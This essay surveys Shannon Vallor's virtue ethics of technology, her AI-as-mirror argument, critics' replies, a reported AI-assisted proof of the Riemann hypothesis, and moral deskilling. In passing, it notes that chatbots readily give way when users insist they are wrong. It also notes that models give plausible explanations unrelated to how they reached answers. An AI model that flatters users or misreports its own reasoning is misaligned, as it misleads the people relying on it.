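# Shannon Vallor on technomoral virtues and the AI mirror

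## Vallor's career and her theory of technomoral virtues

Shannon Vallor is an American philosopher of technology who holds a chair in the ethics of data and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. She studies how new technologies change people's character, habits and practices. In her first book, *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she asks how people can live well with technologies whose effects they cannot foresee. In her second, *The AI Mirror* (2024), she asks what present-day AI is and how it changes people's idea of themselves. The title comes from her claim that such systems reflect the human data they are trained on.

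Vallor's work belongs to virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that start from good character rather than from rules or consequences. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is central to it and means the trained ability to judge what a particular situation morally requires. Discussions of her work also often use three terms from the AI debate. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of abilities, though people dispute its exact definition. An existential risk, in this debate, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Vallor (2016) opens *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to her first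 book, with a warning of that kind. In a 2014 open letter, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

### Career

Vallor was the first in her family to go to university. She began at a community college, studying in the evenings while working full time, and later earned a doctorate at Boston College, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Professor Shannon Vallor*. In 2003 she joined Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. A few years later she started teaching a course on technology and ethics, and her students' reaction to the classes on social media and smartphones persuaded her to write about the subject. She also ran training sessions for corporate leaders at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

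In July 2018 she became a consulting AI ethicist for Google's cloud business, where she helped to set up reviews under the company's AI Principles. That December she also became a visiting researcher, according to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*. Her work for Google ended in 2020, though some biographies still list it as current. She told the University of Edinburgh's *Towards a technomoral future* that anyone who wants to shape technology has to understand the motives, incentives and cultures that drive its development, and that seeing these from inside had made her research "far better". In an interview for Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's *The Future's Not Written* (2025), she said that working with industry developers had convinced her that the next wave of AI tools, including language models, would pose "huge new challenges for humanity", a conviction that led to *The AI Mirror*.

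Vallor moved to Edinburgh in February 2020 to take up the Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence, and launched the Centre for Technomoral Futures there six months later. She now co-directs the centre, according to her University of Edinburgh staff profile, *Shannon Vallor*. With Ewa Luger she also directs BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a six-year, £15.9 million programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI. BRAID is still active, and Macapagal (2026) reported in November, in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy*, that research it funded had influenced the AI strategy of Ukraine's public broadcaster. The American Philosophical Association named Vallor the winner of its 2026 Barwise Prize, according to *APA Announces Fall 2025 Prize Winners* in Philosophy News.

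### The argument of *Technology and the Virtues*

The book starts from Vallor's claim that technologies invite certain patterns of thought, behaviour and valuing, and close off or obscure others. The bow and arrow, for example, let people kill both animals and rivals from a safe distance. Virtue ethicists hold that people become what they repeatedly do, so a device that changes what someone does every day will in time change who that person is. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2022), Vallor traced the idea to the way the first smartphones and Facebook were remaking her students' relationships, and to how her own days changed after Twitter.

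Vallor uses the term *acute technosocial opacity* for our inability to foresee how fast-changing technologies will alter social life. She thinks it is much easier to predict the general shape of future inventions than to work out how people will use them and be affected by them. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their followers' children would face roughly the same moral situations that they themselves faced, but nobody can assume that now. An ideal loses its influence on people who cannot picture the life it is supposed to improve.

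Vallor thinks opacity does the most damage to the two leading modern ethical theories. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires a person to act only on principles that she could will everyone in a similar case to follow. To apply it to a world of constant surveillance, she would have to know who controls the recordings, who can see them and what those people do with them. Utilitarianism requires people to choose whatever is likely to bring the most happiness to everyone affected, so they have to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. Nanomedicine or geoengineering might prevent a planetary disaster or cause one, and nobody knows enough to calculate the odds. John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, conceded that the theory depends on centuries of accumulated experience about what makes people happy, and Vallor doubts how much of that experience still applies.

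The case against Kant is weaker than the case against utilitarianism. Kant's test applies to the principle behind an intended act, such as recording a neighbour without asking, and a person can often judge that principle without predicting the future of a whole society. Utilitarians can also reply that where calculation fails, they can recommend the traits and rules of thumb that have served people best, which is close to Vallor's own advice. Opacity is a problem for virtue ethics too, since it is hard to know which traits a strange future will reward. Vallor grants much of this. She writes that no ethical framework can remove the opacity, and she offers a strategy for coping with it, the equivalent of "a blind man's cane". John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), renamed the difficulty "the moral problem of accelerating change". The new name is useful because the future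 has always been hard to predict, and the argument depends on how quickly old experience becomes outdated.

Climate change, new pathogens and shocks in global markets cross borders, and no community can handle them by its own customs alone. Vallor also cites the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who warn that science has given people the power to make worthwhile life on the planet permanently impossible. She concludes that humanity needs a moral framework that allows for many ideas of the good life but is still firm enough to support joint decisions. She proposes virtue ethics because it trains judgment for cases that existing rules don't cover, and because several cultures already have a version of it.

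This programme is circular in a way that Vallor calls a "bootstrapping problem". People need moral wisdom about technology to see why they should work to acquire it, and by her account they don't have enough. She proposes a gradual solution, in which ordinary moral education motivates some people to design and adopt slightly better technologies, those technologies encourage better habits, and the habits lead to wiser design. This is a reasonable account of how improvement could continue once it has begun. But bad designs and bad habits can reinforce each other in the same way, and she thinks that to a large extent they already do.

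### Three traditions, seven elements and twelve virtues

In Vallor's account, Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha share a basic ethical structure, though she does not claim that they agree about how to live. The review *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018) lists four commitments they have in common: some idea of the highest human good, a view of virtues as cultivated states of character, a practical path for cultivating them, and a picture of what human beings are generally like.

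Each tradition also contributes something of its own. Vallor takes from Aristotle the concept of practical wisdom and the account of a virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency. Confucian thought adds an ethics of family life, a subject that interested Aristotle little, and treats ritual as something that can stay responsive rather than become rigid. Buddhist thought contributes attention to suffering and vulnerability, and a habit of looking at the moral whole. Vallor feels free to discard the rest, including Aristotle's views on women and slavery.

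The philosopher Emily McRae asked whether the Buddhist material added anything substantial to a basically Aristotelian theory. In her 2017 reply, *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, Vallor answers that English-language work on virtue too often treats the Greeks as the sole inventors of the subject, and that people with irreconcilable ideas of the good life now have to deliberate together. Those are good reasons to include Buddhism, but they don't yet show that the theory would come out differently without it. Vallor gives a better answer elsewhere in the reply, where she makes concern for beings outside one's own circle a core requirement of her theory and writes that if Aristotle had no such notion, "so much the worse for Aristotle". This concern is central in Buddhist and Confucian ethics but obscure in Aristotle.

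That requirement is the last of seven elements of moral self-cultivation, which the online summary *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"* sets out with her wording:

1. *Moral habituation*: a person repeats right actions, usually with admired people as guides, until what was once unpleasant becomes easy and even enjoyable.
2. *Relational understanding*: she sees what a situation asks of her as a parent, colleague or citizen, where other theories would have her imagine an impartial observer.
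3. *Reflective self-examination*: she regularly compares her conduct with her ideals.
4. *Intentional self-direction of moral development*: she takes responsibility for her character because she wants to be good.
5. *Perceptual attention to moral salience*: she notices the facts that call for a response. Vallor finds the classical authors thin on how anyone learns this.
6. *Prudential judgment*: she chooses fitting and effective means to a good end in the case at hand.
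7. *Appropriate extension of moral concern*: she cares for the right beings, at the right time and to the right degree. Vallor considers this the hardest to cultivate.

These practices build and sustain the technomoral virtues, character traits adapted to life with new technologies. Vallor lists twelve and presents the list as provisional.

| Virtue | Vallor's account in brief |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respect for truth, with the practical skill to express it well |
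| Self-control | The ability to choose, and ideally to want, what most helps people flourish |
| Humility | Recognition of the limits of technical knowledge, without blind faith that technology brings mastery |
| Justice | A steady concern for fair shares of technology's benefits and risks, and for people's rights and dignity |
| Courage | Intelligent fear and hope about technology's dangers and opportunities |
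| Empathy | Openness to being moved to caring action by other people's emotions |
| Care | A skilled and attentive readiness to meet others' needs in person |
| Civility | A sincere disposition to deliberate and cooperate with fellow citizens of a networked world |
| Flexibility | Skill in adjusting action, belief and feeling to new or unstable conditions |
| Perspective | The disposition to understand moral events as parts of a larger whole |
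| Magnanimity | Moral ambition and leadership that rise above petty quarrels |
| Technomoral wisdom | Practical wisdom that joins and directs the other eleven |

Vallor calls these virtues "new alignments of our existing moral capacities", not new traits. Humility is one example, and mssv's blog review *Technology and the Virtues* (2018) quotes a passage on it at length. Techno-optimists have too little humility and assume that every innovation is good and that more technology can fix every side effect. Techno-pessimists make the opposite error and forget how far technique made human beings what they are. The humble person is between the two, hopeful about human inventiveness but wary of systems she does not fully understand.

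### An example from social media

The last part of the book applies the framework to social media, surveillance, robots (including care robots) and biomedical enhancement. In discussing social media, Vallor considers someone who voices a common, mildly ignorant prejudice. At a wedding, she thinks, a civil guest may let the remark pass to keep the peace, unless it is directed at another guest. But she considers habitual silence at town meetings or in classrooms a vice, and she treats Twitter like the classroom. A user who answers the remark there with reasons shows civility and probably some courage, while one who answers with threats shows neither, and the platform may justly delete the post or block the account. Vallor wants practical wisdom for such cases because no rule like "always object" or "always be polite" gets them all right.

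Vallor told the Carnegie Council that Twitter had widened public debate and let in people who could not leave their homes. But civility also requires deliberation, which means listening to others and reaching decisions with them, and the site's design does little to support it. People post an opinion, attack someone else's and move on. In her chapter, she also argues that constant notifications wear down self-control, that media multitasking splits the attention on which empathy depends, and that presenting oneself to an audience tests honesty, humility and perspective.

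Vallor wants people to study those who have fitted social media into a healthy life, and to redesign habits and platforms accordingly. mssv found some of her technical suggestions naive, and noted that websites had already tried making readers pass a quiz before commenting, without success. The framework works well for distinguishing civil from uncivil conduct on Twitter, but a larger uncertainty is how far Twitter changes anyone's character. That is a causal question, and the answer depends partly on what the same people would otherwise be doing with their time.

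### Objections, and the case for civic virtues

The philosopher Benjamin Huff, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found its call to cultivate virtue hard to resist but was less persuaded that the situation is new. He points out that human activity has always depended on the tools at hand, so virtue has always been technomoral. Long before smartphones, the move from farms to factories broke up families and local communities and made virtue harder to cultivate. Howard Curzer raised a related doubt in *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018), a critical response in *Philosophy & Technology*. Vallor replied to him that a virtue can be "particularly essential" today without being more essential than it used to be; it may stand out among the traits that people now need. That reply also answers Huff's point, though it makes the book's argument less dramatic.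 She maintains that a few virtues are more essential than before, because people who can ruin the air and water of distant countries or future generations need wider empathy and perspective than anyone needed in ancient Athens.

The pace of change does seem new, as Huff allows, and it creates a problem for Vallor's own remedy. Habits take time to form, and if the setting changes faster than that, nobody can acquire the virtues that suit it. Vallor concedes that there may be a limit to how fluid habits can become and still be habits. In that case, she says, there may also be a limit to how often new technologies ought to disrupt social life, and the innovators should be the ones to give way. This is a bigger conclusion than one would expect from the book's emphasis on personal cultivation.

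Huff also doubts that the list is coherent. Honesty and courage each concern a particular kind of good or danger, but an Aristotelian could say that flexibility and perspective are features of every virtue, since nobody is properly brave or just without adapting to circumstances and seeing the larger picture. The objection seems right, though it only slightly weakens a list that Vallor offers as a starting point. Huff himself thinks the looseness reveals aspects of moral life that a tidier scheme would hide, and he suggests two additions: discretion about what to share, and the resolve to keep one's moral bearings among people who see things very differently.

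His complaint that the framework remains highly abstract is more serious. Vallor admits that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like, and Huff suspects that the same is true of most of her virtues. She had faulted Kant's principle for being so general that it doesn't describe the moral life of any actual time or place, and a reader could object to "an exemplary respect for truth" on much the same grounds. Her theory can answer that in virtue ethics, exemplary people and long practice supply the detail that definitions leave out. But Huff observes that exemplars only work inside a community that trusts them and agrees on who they are, and industrial society has been breaking up such communities for more than a century.

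This is also why he thinks global agreement on the virtues is out of reach for the foreseeable future. The Augustinian City of God, the Muslim Ummah, the liberal "free world" and the Marxist workers' movement all tried to unite people around shared moral principles, and the contest between them is still unresolved. Vallor's best reply is that she never needed agreement on that scale. The book describes a *pros hen* ("toward one") pluralism, in which different moral traditions share only the practical aim of finding "some way to live well with one another". She later compared it to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share some civic virtues and otherwise keep their own ways. Huff accepts a version of this, and thinks a shared vocabulary for discussing virtue would be worth having even without a shared ethic.

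Vallor's pluralism is less modest than it sounds, however. She judges local norms partly by whether they let people take part in global moral life, and she rules out any ideal of "feminine virtue" that would keep women from education or public life. Many readers will agree with her, but societies that hold such ideals will not, and the framework was supposed to make cooperation possible with them too.

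The most constructive proposal came from Don Howard, another critic in *Philosophy & Technology*. He suggested adding civic virtues, which help communities of people who make, sell, use and regulate technology to function well. His main example is "Socratism", the habit of regularly questioning a community's aims and practices. Vallor embraced the idea, writing that individuals who use technology wisely in their own lives are not enough to look after global systems of finance, defence, food production and communication. She proposed a further virtue of mediation, which is skill in mending conflicts between third parties.

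By 2022 she put the point more strongly, telling the Carnegie Council that an ethics of individual character "doesn't cut it" for problems that cross national and cultural boundaries. She had seen people in Silicon Valley with good long-term aims struggle to find investment because economic, political and media incentives worked against them. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* had already raised this problem with the 2016 book, arguing that some people profit from a less thoughtful public and that a list of virtues gives them no reason to stop. Even an engineer with all twelve virtues could fail to persuade their colleagues.

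Civic virtues would help here if companies and agencies could have them. In 2017 Vallor asked whether they can, and said she did not know how to resolve the question. Most virtue traditions hold that character requires the right beliefs, feelings and motives as well as reliable conduct. A firm that keeps acting bravely may have a virtue of its own, or it may just employ brave people, in which case its conduct could change if they left.

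## The argument that AI is a mirror of past human data

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor turns from technology in general to machine learning. She thinks it is more accurate, and safer, to think of AI products as mirrors than as minds, the metaphor the AI industry encourages. She summarized the idea in *In a Mirror, Dimly*, her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh in October 2024. She granted there that no metaphor is perfect, but said a physicist had told her after a talk that language models really do function as mirrors, only built from mathematics instead of glass.

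### Surface, light and image

An image in a glass mirror depends on a polished surface and the light that hits it. Vallor compares the surface to the learning algorithm and the model it produces. The model is a large mathematical structure, and the algorithm specifies how that structure changes as data pass through it. She asks her audience to imagine glass that light could change, so that it reflected better the more light fell on it. By the end of training, the surface is fully or almost fully polished.

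In Vallor's metaphor, data are the light and the trained model is the mirror's surface. During training, books, essays and social media posts set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A question typed later is new light falling on the surface, and the answer is the reflected image, which Vallor describes as a composite of all the data that went into the model. The answer sounds intelligent because intelligent people produced the data.

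Vallor applies the mirror metaphor mainly to AI systems that learn from large amounts of human-generated data, such as image generators and the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, also includes the algorithms that help decide parole, hiring and what people see online. The metaphor would be a poor fit for a chess program that follows hand-written rules.

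Vallor argues that AI mirrors can reveal what people could not otherwise see, such as early signs of cancer in medical data. They can also magnify existing imbalances. When someone asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a CEO, it produced no images of women, which exaggerates a real imbalance and which Vallor also treats as a distortion. A more absurd distortion is a news item by Grok, the chatbot on X, in which New York's mayor sent police into the subway to shoot an earthquake before it could strike again. Vallor is grateful for such errors because they break the illusion of a mind, but she insists that there is no more thinking behind the correct answers than behind the silly ones.

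It is hard to think of an output that would count against the mirror metaphor, because a correct answer can be called a faithful reflection and a false one a distortion. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, expect some readers to wonder whether the analogy supports everything Vallor wants it to. The metaphor does help people ask whose data a system reflects and how faithfully, but whether AI can think or invent needs a separate argument.

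### Narcissus and other mirrors

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Narcissus falls in love with his reflection in a pool and dies beside it. Vallor sees two dangers in the story. The first is that Narcissus mistakes an image for another person, as she thinks people do when they believe a chatbot has a mind. Speaking to New Humanist (2024), she compared those who fear AI as a rival to a kitten fighting its reflection. The second is that Narcissus cannot leave the pool. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes her description of Narcissus as "fixated, confined, and immobilized", and sees something similar in people who prefer AI partners to human ones, or who enjoy how readily a chatbot gives way when they insist it is wrong. He adds that a language model, unlike a hand mirror that shows one face, draws on the writing of a whole society, so a curious user can look well beyond herself.

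Story expects the confusion about minds to pass. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in the Cottingley fairies because he had seen photographs of them, and people have since learned what a photograph can prove. The same may well happen with chatbots. But people may stay attached to chatbots even after they understand them, as Ovid's Narcissus stays after realising that he is looking at himself.

Looking backwards can also help people to change. Smith and Bakiner describe Vallor's contrasting figure of Prudentia, the Roman image of practical wisdom, who holds a mirror to learn from the past and examine herself. Story argues that if AI is a mirror, it belongs with memoirs, rituals, oral traditions, art forms and the methods of historians, which all show people images of themselves. Each has its own value. A memoir, for instance, conveys thoughts and feelings that a chronicle leaves out. He quotes the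 memoirist Mary Karr, who thinks that people cannot choose freely today without understanding how the past influences them.

Vallor emphasizes autofabrication, José Ortega y Gasset's term for the human task of making oneself through choices, and Story suggests that AI might be unusually useful for it. For example, a model trained on millions of documents could reveal habits in how a society writes about disability that no single memoirist would notice. Story's complaint that Vallor spends too little time on such possibilities seems fair, though Vallor accepts that AI can expose injustices. She objects to people treating AI's reflection of the past as a view of the future.

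### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, Vallor's argument runs like this:

1. A model takes its structure from the data that trained it.
2. Those data record the past, and they record some people far more fully than others.
3. The model's outputs extend the patterns in the data.
4. A reflection of thought is not thought.
5. So AI cannot supply the new reasons and values that people need.

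Vallor argues that the dominant economic, political and environmental patterns of human life are unsustainable, so people need new ones, and that a machine that continues the existing patterns will make things worse.

Vallor supports the second premise by pointing out that training data contain too much English and material from young, white men in the Northern Hemisphere. Robert Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, replies that developers do not want to be restrictive, and that OpenAI has been making deals with publishers such as *Le Monde* and the *Financial Times*. More varied sources would make the data less lopsided. The data would still come from the past, but so does everything humans have learned.

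Vallor therefore needs a difference between people and models that is more fundamental than the source of their information, and she finds it in the experience of time. She says people live with an open future and can decide to break with a pattern, while a model can only project the pattern forward. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this contrast between prediction and imagination the book's most original claim.

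Her evidence for the third premise is weaker. Vallor asked language models for styles of art that nobody had invented yet, and they suggested bio-sculpture and multisensory art, which already exist. Most people would do no better, and artists usually arrive at a new style by making things, not by answering a question. She also considers the objection that models have built-in randomness, and that raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely outputs more common. She replies that a higher temperature only draws on a wider spread of the same historical patterns, so the result is "just a slightly wilder guess". She is right that the probabilities come from past data, but a model can use patterns learned from old sentences to write sentences that nobody has written before, and some of those may be true and important.

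The fourth premise rests on Vallor's claim that a reflected mind does not think, just as a reflected flame does not burn. But a pocket calculator really does add, even though it feels nothing. People who disagree about machine minds disagree about whether thinking is more like burning or more like adding, and the mirror comparison doesn't settle which is right. Vallor gave a separate reason for her view in a 2024 interview with Nautilus: "Thinking without experience is like water without the hydrogen." Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that made language models possible, holds that people understand language in much the same way as the models do. Vallor told the magazine that brains and models are only superficially alike, and that she isn't opposed in principle to building machine minds but doesn't think anyone is doing so now.

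Vallor often joins the claim that AI has no lived experience, and so understands nothing, with the claim that it cannot produce anything new. Neither follows from the other. Natural selection, for example, experiences nothing, yet it produced the eye. Even if Vallor is right about experience, she still has to show that AI can't produce anything new.

### Can AI produce something new?

Training now involves more than the imitation Vallor describes. Language models still begin by learning to predict human text. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. On a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so training can strengthen a method that appears nowhere in the human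 record. The first attempts still come from what the model learned by imitation, and people still choose the tasks. But human data is no longer the only thing shaping the model, so the first and third premises are no longer strictly true.

Many of these models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether this is reasoning. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that a team at Apple reported that such models failed on surprisingly simple problems, and that soon afterwards models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Vallor gave the example of models that were asked how to take a goat across a river by boat. They proposed a string of pointless trips because they were copying a well-known puzzle that also involves a wolf and a cabbage. The example illustrates well how imitation can go wrong, but it is poor evidence about the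 models of 2026.

Much better evidence comes from work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros lie helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to take a "real stab" at the problem. The attempt failed, but it unexpectedly led to progress on a related question, raising the minimum share of zeros known to behave as the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the work showed that AI could do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it.

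On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the reasoning. Alpöge's part also mattered, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

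Vallor told her Edinburgh audience that AI mirrors can only reflect "the shapes of the thoughts we've already had". If that includes solutions to problems, the claim is false, because AI has produced a proof that nobody had written down before.

Vallor could answer that the proof only recombines old techniques. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new kind of mathematics was necessary. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, look forward to explanations of the "new ideas" in the proof, and Williams thinks it is too long and too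 rough for anyone to judge yet. If Zador is right, Vallor can say that the proof is not an example of AI inventing a new kind of mathematics, but that would not show that AI can only repeat the past. Much human invention also combines existing things, and people had failed to find this combination in 167 years.

Vallor credits AI with more in science than her claim that it mirrors past human data would suggest. In the discussion after her lecture, she praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, for solving a problem that might have taken people decades or centuries. Her claim is more plausible if it is about values and aims.

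### Why values may be different

That narrower claim has a good defence, though it is a reconstruction and not an argument taken from Vallor. Lean can check whether a proof is valid without relying on human opinion, so developers can train a model directly on whether its proofs are valid. No program can test whether a new conception of justice is good, so developers who want better moral answers have to reward what human raters approve of or what fits principles that people have written down. The reward then reflects values that people already hold, and the mirror metaphor applies again.

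In a conversation with Nautilus, Vallor recalled telling the leader of an AGI project that justice has no mathematical solution, because values and interests conflict and cannot all be measured on a single scale, so people have to deliberate and negotiate. He told her that this just meant she was bad at maths.

Some recent evidence fits the defence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. However, the test covered research papers rather than moral arguments, and the team plans to repeat it as models improve.

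A more basic difficulty is that people have no automatic way to check moral claims either. The campaigners who first argued for abolishing slavery could not verify their claims with a program, and they still changed what others thought was right. The lack of a checker explains why companies can't train moral invention the way they train theorem-proving, but it doesn't prove that a machine could never invent moral ideas.

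Lived experience may matter to where new values come from. Vallor remembers being a bored only child who picked up her mother's guitar, and she says such things became important to her because she chose them. She thinks nothing is at stake for an AI storyteller, which has no future to make for itself. If new values begin when somebody starts to care about something, a system that cares about nothing can't originate them. It could still write an argument nobody had made before, which a person could find convincing and start to live by. So Vallor has decent grounds for doubting that today's AI can hold new values, but weaker grounds for doubting that it can suggest new reasons to people.

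### The space of reasons

Vallor also argues that AI has no place in what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the practice of justifying claims to one another. She pictures people moving through this space together, trying out objections and looking for new routes. She compares a language model to a robot that a catapult has thrown onto a mountain top. If asked how to climb the mountain, the robot will invent a path. Similarly, a model asked to explain its answer produces the most plausible-sounding explanation, which may be unrelated to how it reached that answer. She called the results "reason-like shapes" when speaking to Nautilus. Hudson also reports a political worry that officials who rely on an AI system gain a "virtually bulletproof accountability shield" when nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions.

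Hudson doubts that AI has to stay outside the space of reasons. His first example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which gave people a strong sense of being heard and understood. Hudson asks what more anyone could require. Surely much more is required, since ELIZA followed simple rules for turning a user's remarks back into questions, and a person can feel understood without anyone having justified anything. Hudson's argument is stronger when he quotes Sellars, for whom the space of reasons involves "justifying and being able to justify what one says". Hudson thinks this sounds like something language models can do.

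The Riemann proof strengthens his case because it is a justification that anyone with a suitable computer can check, whether or not Claude could truthfully describe how it found the proof. Vallor's complaint about invented explanations concerns how a system reached its answer, but a proof establishes that the answer is right. Mathematicians may also have no idea where an insight came from, and their colleagues still accept the theorem.

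So far nobody can follow the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages (Alpöge first claimed over 250,000, but later admitted this was a joke). McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people understanding. This captures much of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it seems too strict as an account of justification, since everyone now has excellent reason to believe the hypothesis. Mathematicians can read Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page rival draft, written without AI, but they are still working out whether it is correct.

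Hudson is right, then, that a machine's output can serve as a reason. Vallor can still deny that the machine is a participant, because a participant stands by what they say and either answers objections or changes their mind. Vallor told Nautilus that a model is not "committed" to the train of thought it presents. This hardly matters for a theorem, because programs can check the proof without a committed author to defend it. But if an algorithm has helped to deny a prisoner parole, no such program can check the decision, and the prisoner needs a person who can give the reasons and reconsider them.

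## How relying on AI could weaken moral and practical wisdom

Officials have to learn how to give reasons for a parole decision and how to reconsider it. Vallor worries that AI will take over the work through which people learn such skills. She calls the result *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral skill when technology leaves people too few chances to practice it.

Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling between 2011 and 2015, well before ChatGPT. She took the word "deskilling" from sociologists of work, who had described how automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills. Deskilled workers may lose pay and independence, but in *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) was more interested in the loss of the skill itself. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even where factories make good furniture, because they think it is good for humans to be able to make beautiful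 and useful things. Vallor thinks moral skills have the same kind of value, but much more of it. On this view, a society where machines did all the caring would have lost something even if everyone received excellent care.

### How moral skill is lost

*Rituals and Machines* (2019), a paper from the University of Hamburg, quotes and explains the version of the argument that Vallor gave in 2015. In steps, it goes like this:

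1. People acquire moral skills, such as comforting someone or telling a hard truth well, through repeated practice and feedback.
2. They get that practice in particular activities, such as nursing, teaching or friendship.
3. A technology takes over an activity, or changes it so that the practice or the feedback disappears.
4. The skills of experienced people fade, and beginners never acquire them.
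5. Practical wisdom and virtue depend on these skills, so they cannot form either.

Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that virtue requires more than skill, since a person may know how to be kind and not bother, or may be kind only for praise. But she considers skill necessary, since someone who sincerely wants to help but has never learned how will often fail.

The third step is the least certain, because a technology that removes one occasion for practice can leave plenty of others or create new ones. Vallor accepts this, writing that whether a technology deskills anyone is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. She recalls that in the 1920s people feared the telephone would ruin the capacity for moral interaction. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Vallor calls the equivalent gain in moral ability *moral upskilling*.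 In 2015 she thought technology had rich potential for it, though market and cultural forces were not encouraging it. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) adds that present technical, political and economic conditions may break the historical pattern of automation eventually creating new areas of human expertise.

Vallor's 2013 example was the soldier, who learns restraint partly by making decisions about force that automated weapons could make instead. She thought the risk would remain even if a person supervised the weapon and could intervene. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more hopeful that good judgment can make such systems safe. In their hypothetical example, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human checks the video and sees no weapon. This safeguard depends on the human's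 good judgment, and if Vallor is right, years of approving a machine's recommendations could weaken that judgment.

### What a carer no longer practises

Vallor also applied the argument to robots that look after sick or elderly people. As *Rituals and Machines* explains, a nurse has to know what a patient needs and also how to provide it in a comforting way. The second involves conversation, touch and empathy, and nurses learn it only through experience with patients.

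A woman who helps her elderly father wash has to notice when he is embarrassed, decide whether to joke or keep quiet, and control her temper when he refuses help. She still does all this if a robot lifts him into the bath, with less strain on her back, but she practises none of it if a robot washes him and chats to him while she is at work. She may love him just as much, but she will handle these moments more clumsily if the robot breaks down, and her children will have had less chance to learn from watching her.

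Vallor accepts robots that relieve carers of specific tasks that overburden them, so that they can concentrate on caring. But such tasks are hard to separate from caring itself. Being lifted can be frightening, and a carer may do much of her reassuring while she lifts. A hospital that buys a lifting robot may also decide that it needs fewer nurses, and then nobody gains time for conversation.

Vallor (2011) argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* only that what carers gain from caring has to count alongside the effects on the people they care for. She could accept that it would be wrong to refuse a father better care from a robot so that his daughter could practise patience. She also thought that robots might sustain or enrich caring in some settings. This seems right, because practice does not always improve people, and a carer who never sleeps through the night may grow resentful.

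*Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021) likewise holds that robots may threaten norms of care but are "by no means necessarily damaging", and warns critics against an exclusionary picture of the ideal carer. This warning matters for Vallor's argument because a robot will usually compare poorly with a patient, attentive daughter, but some people have no such daughter or have one who does not want to provide the care.

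### Thinking, time and self-making

In *The AI Mirror* and her Edinburgh lecture, Vallor extends her concern from the particular skills that care robots threaten to thinking in general, because a language model can do some of the thinking in almost any activity. She compares thinking to mountain climbing, a skill people master by repeatedly attempting difficult peaks. Someone carried to the summit by a flying robot learns nothing about the mountain and is no better prepared for the next one, which may be one that nobody has climbed.

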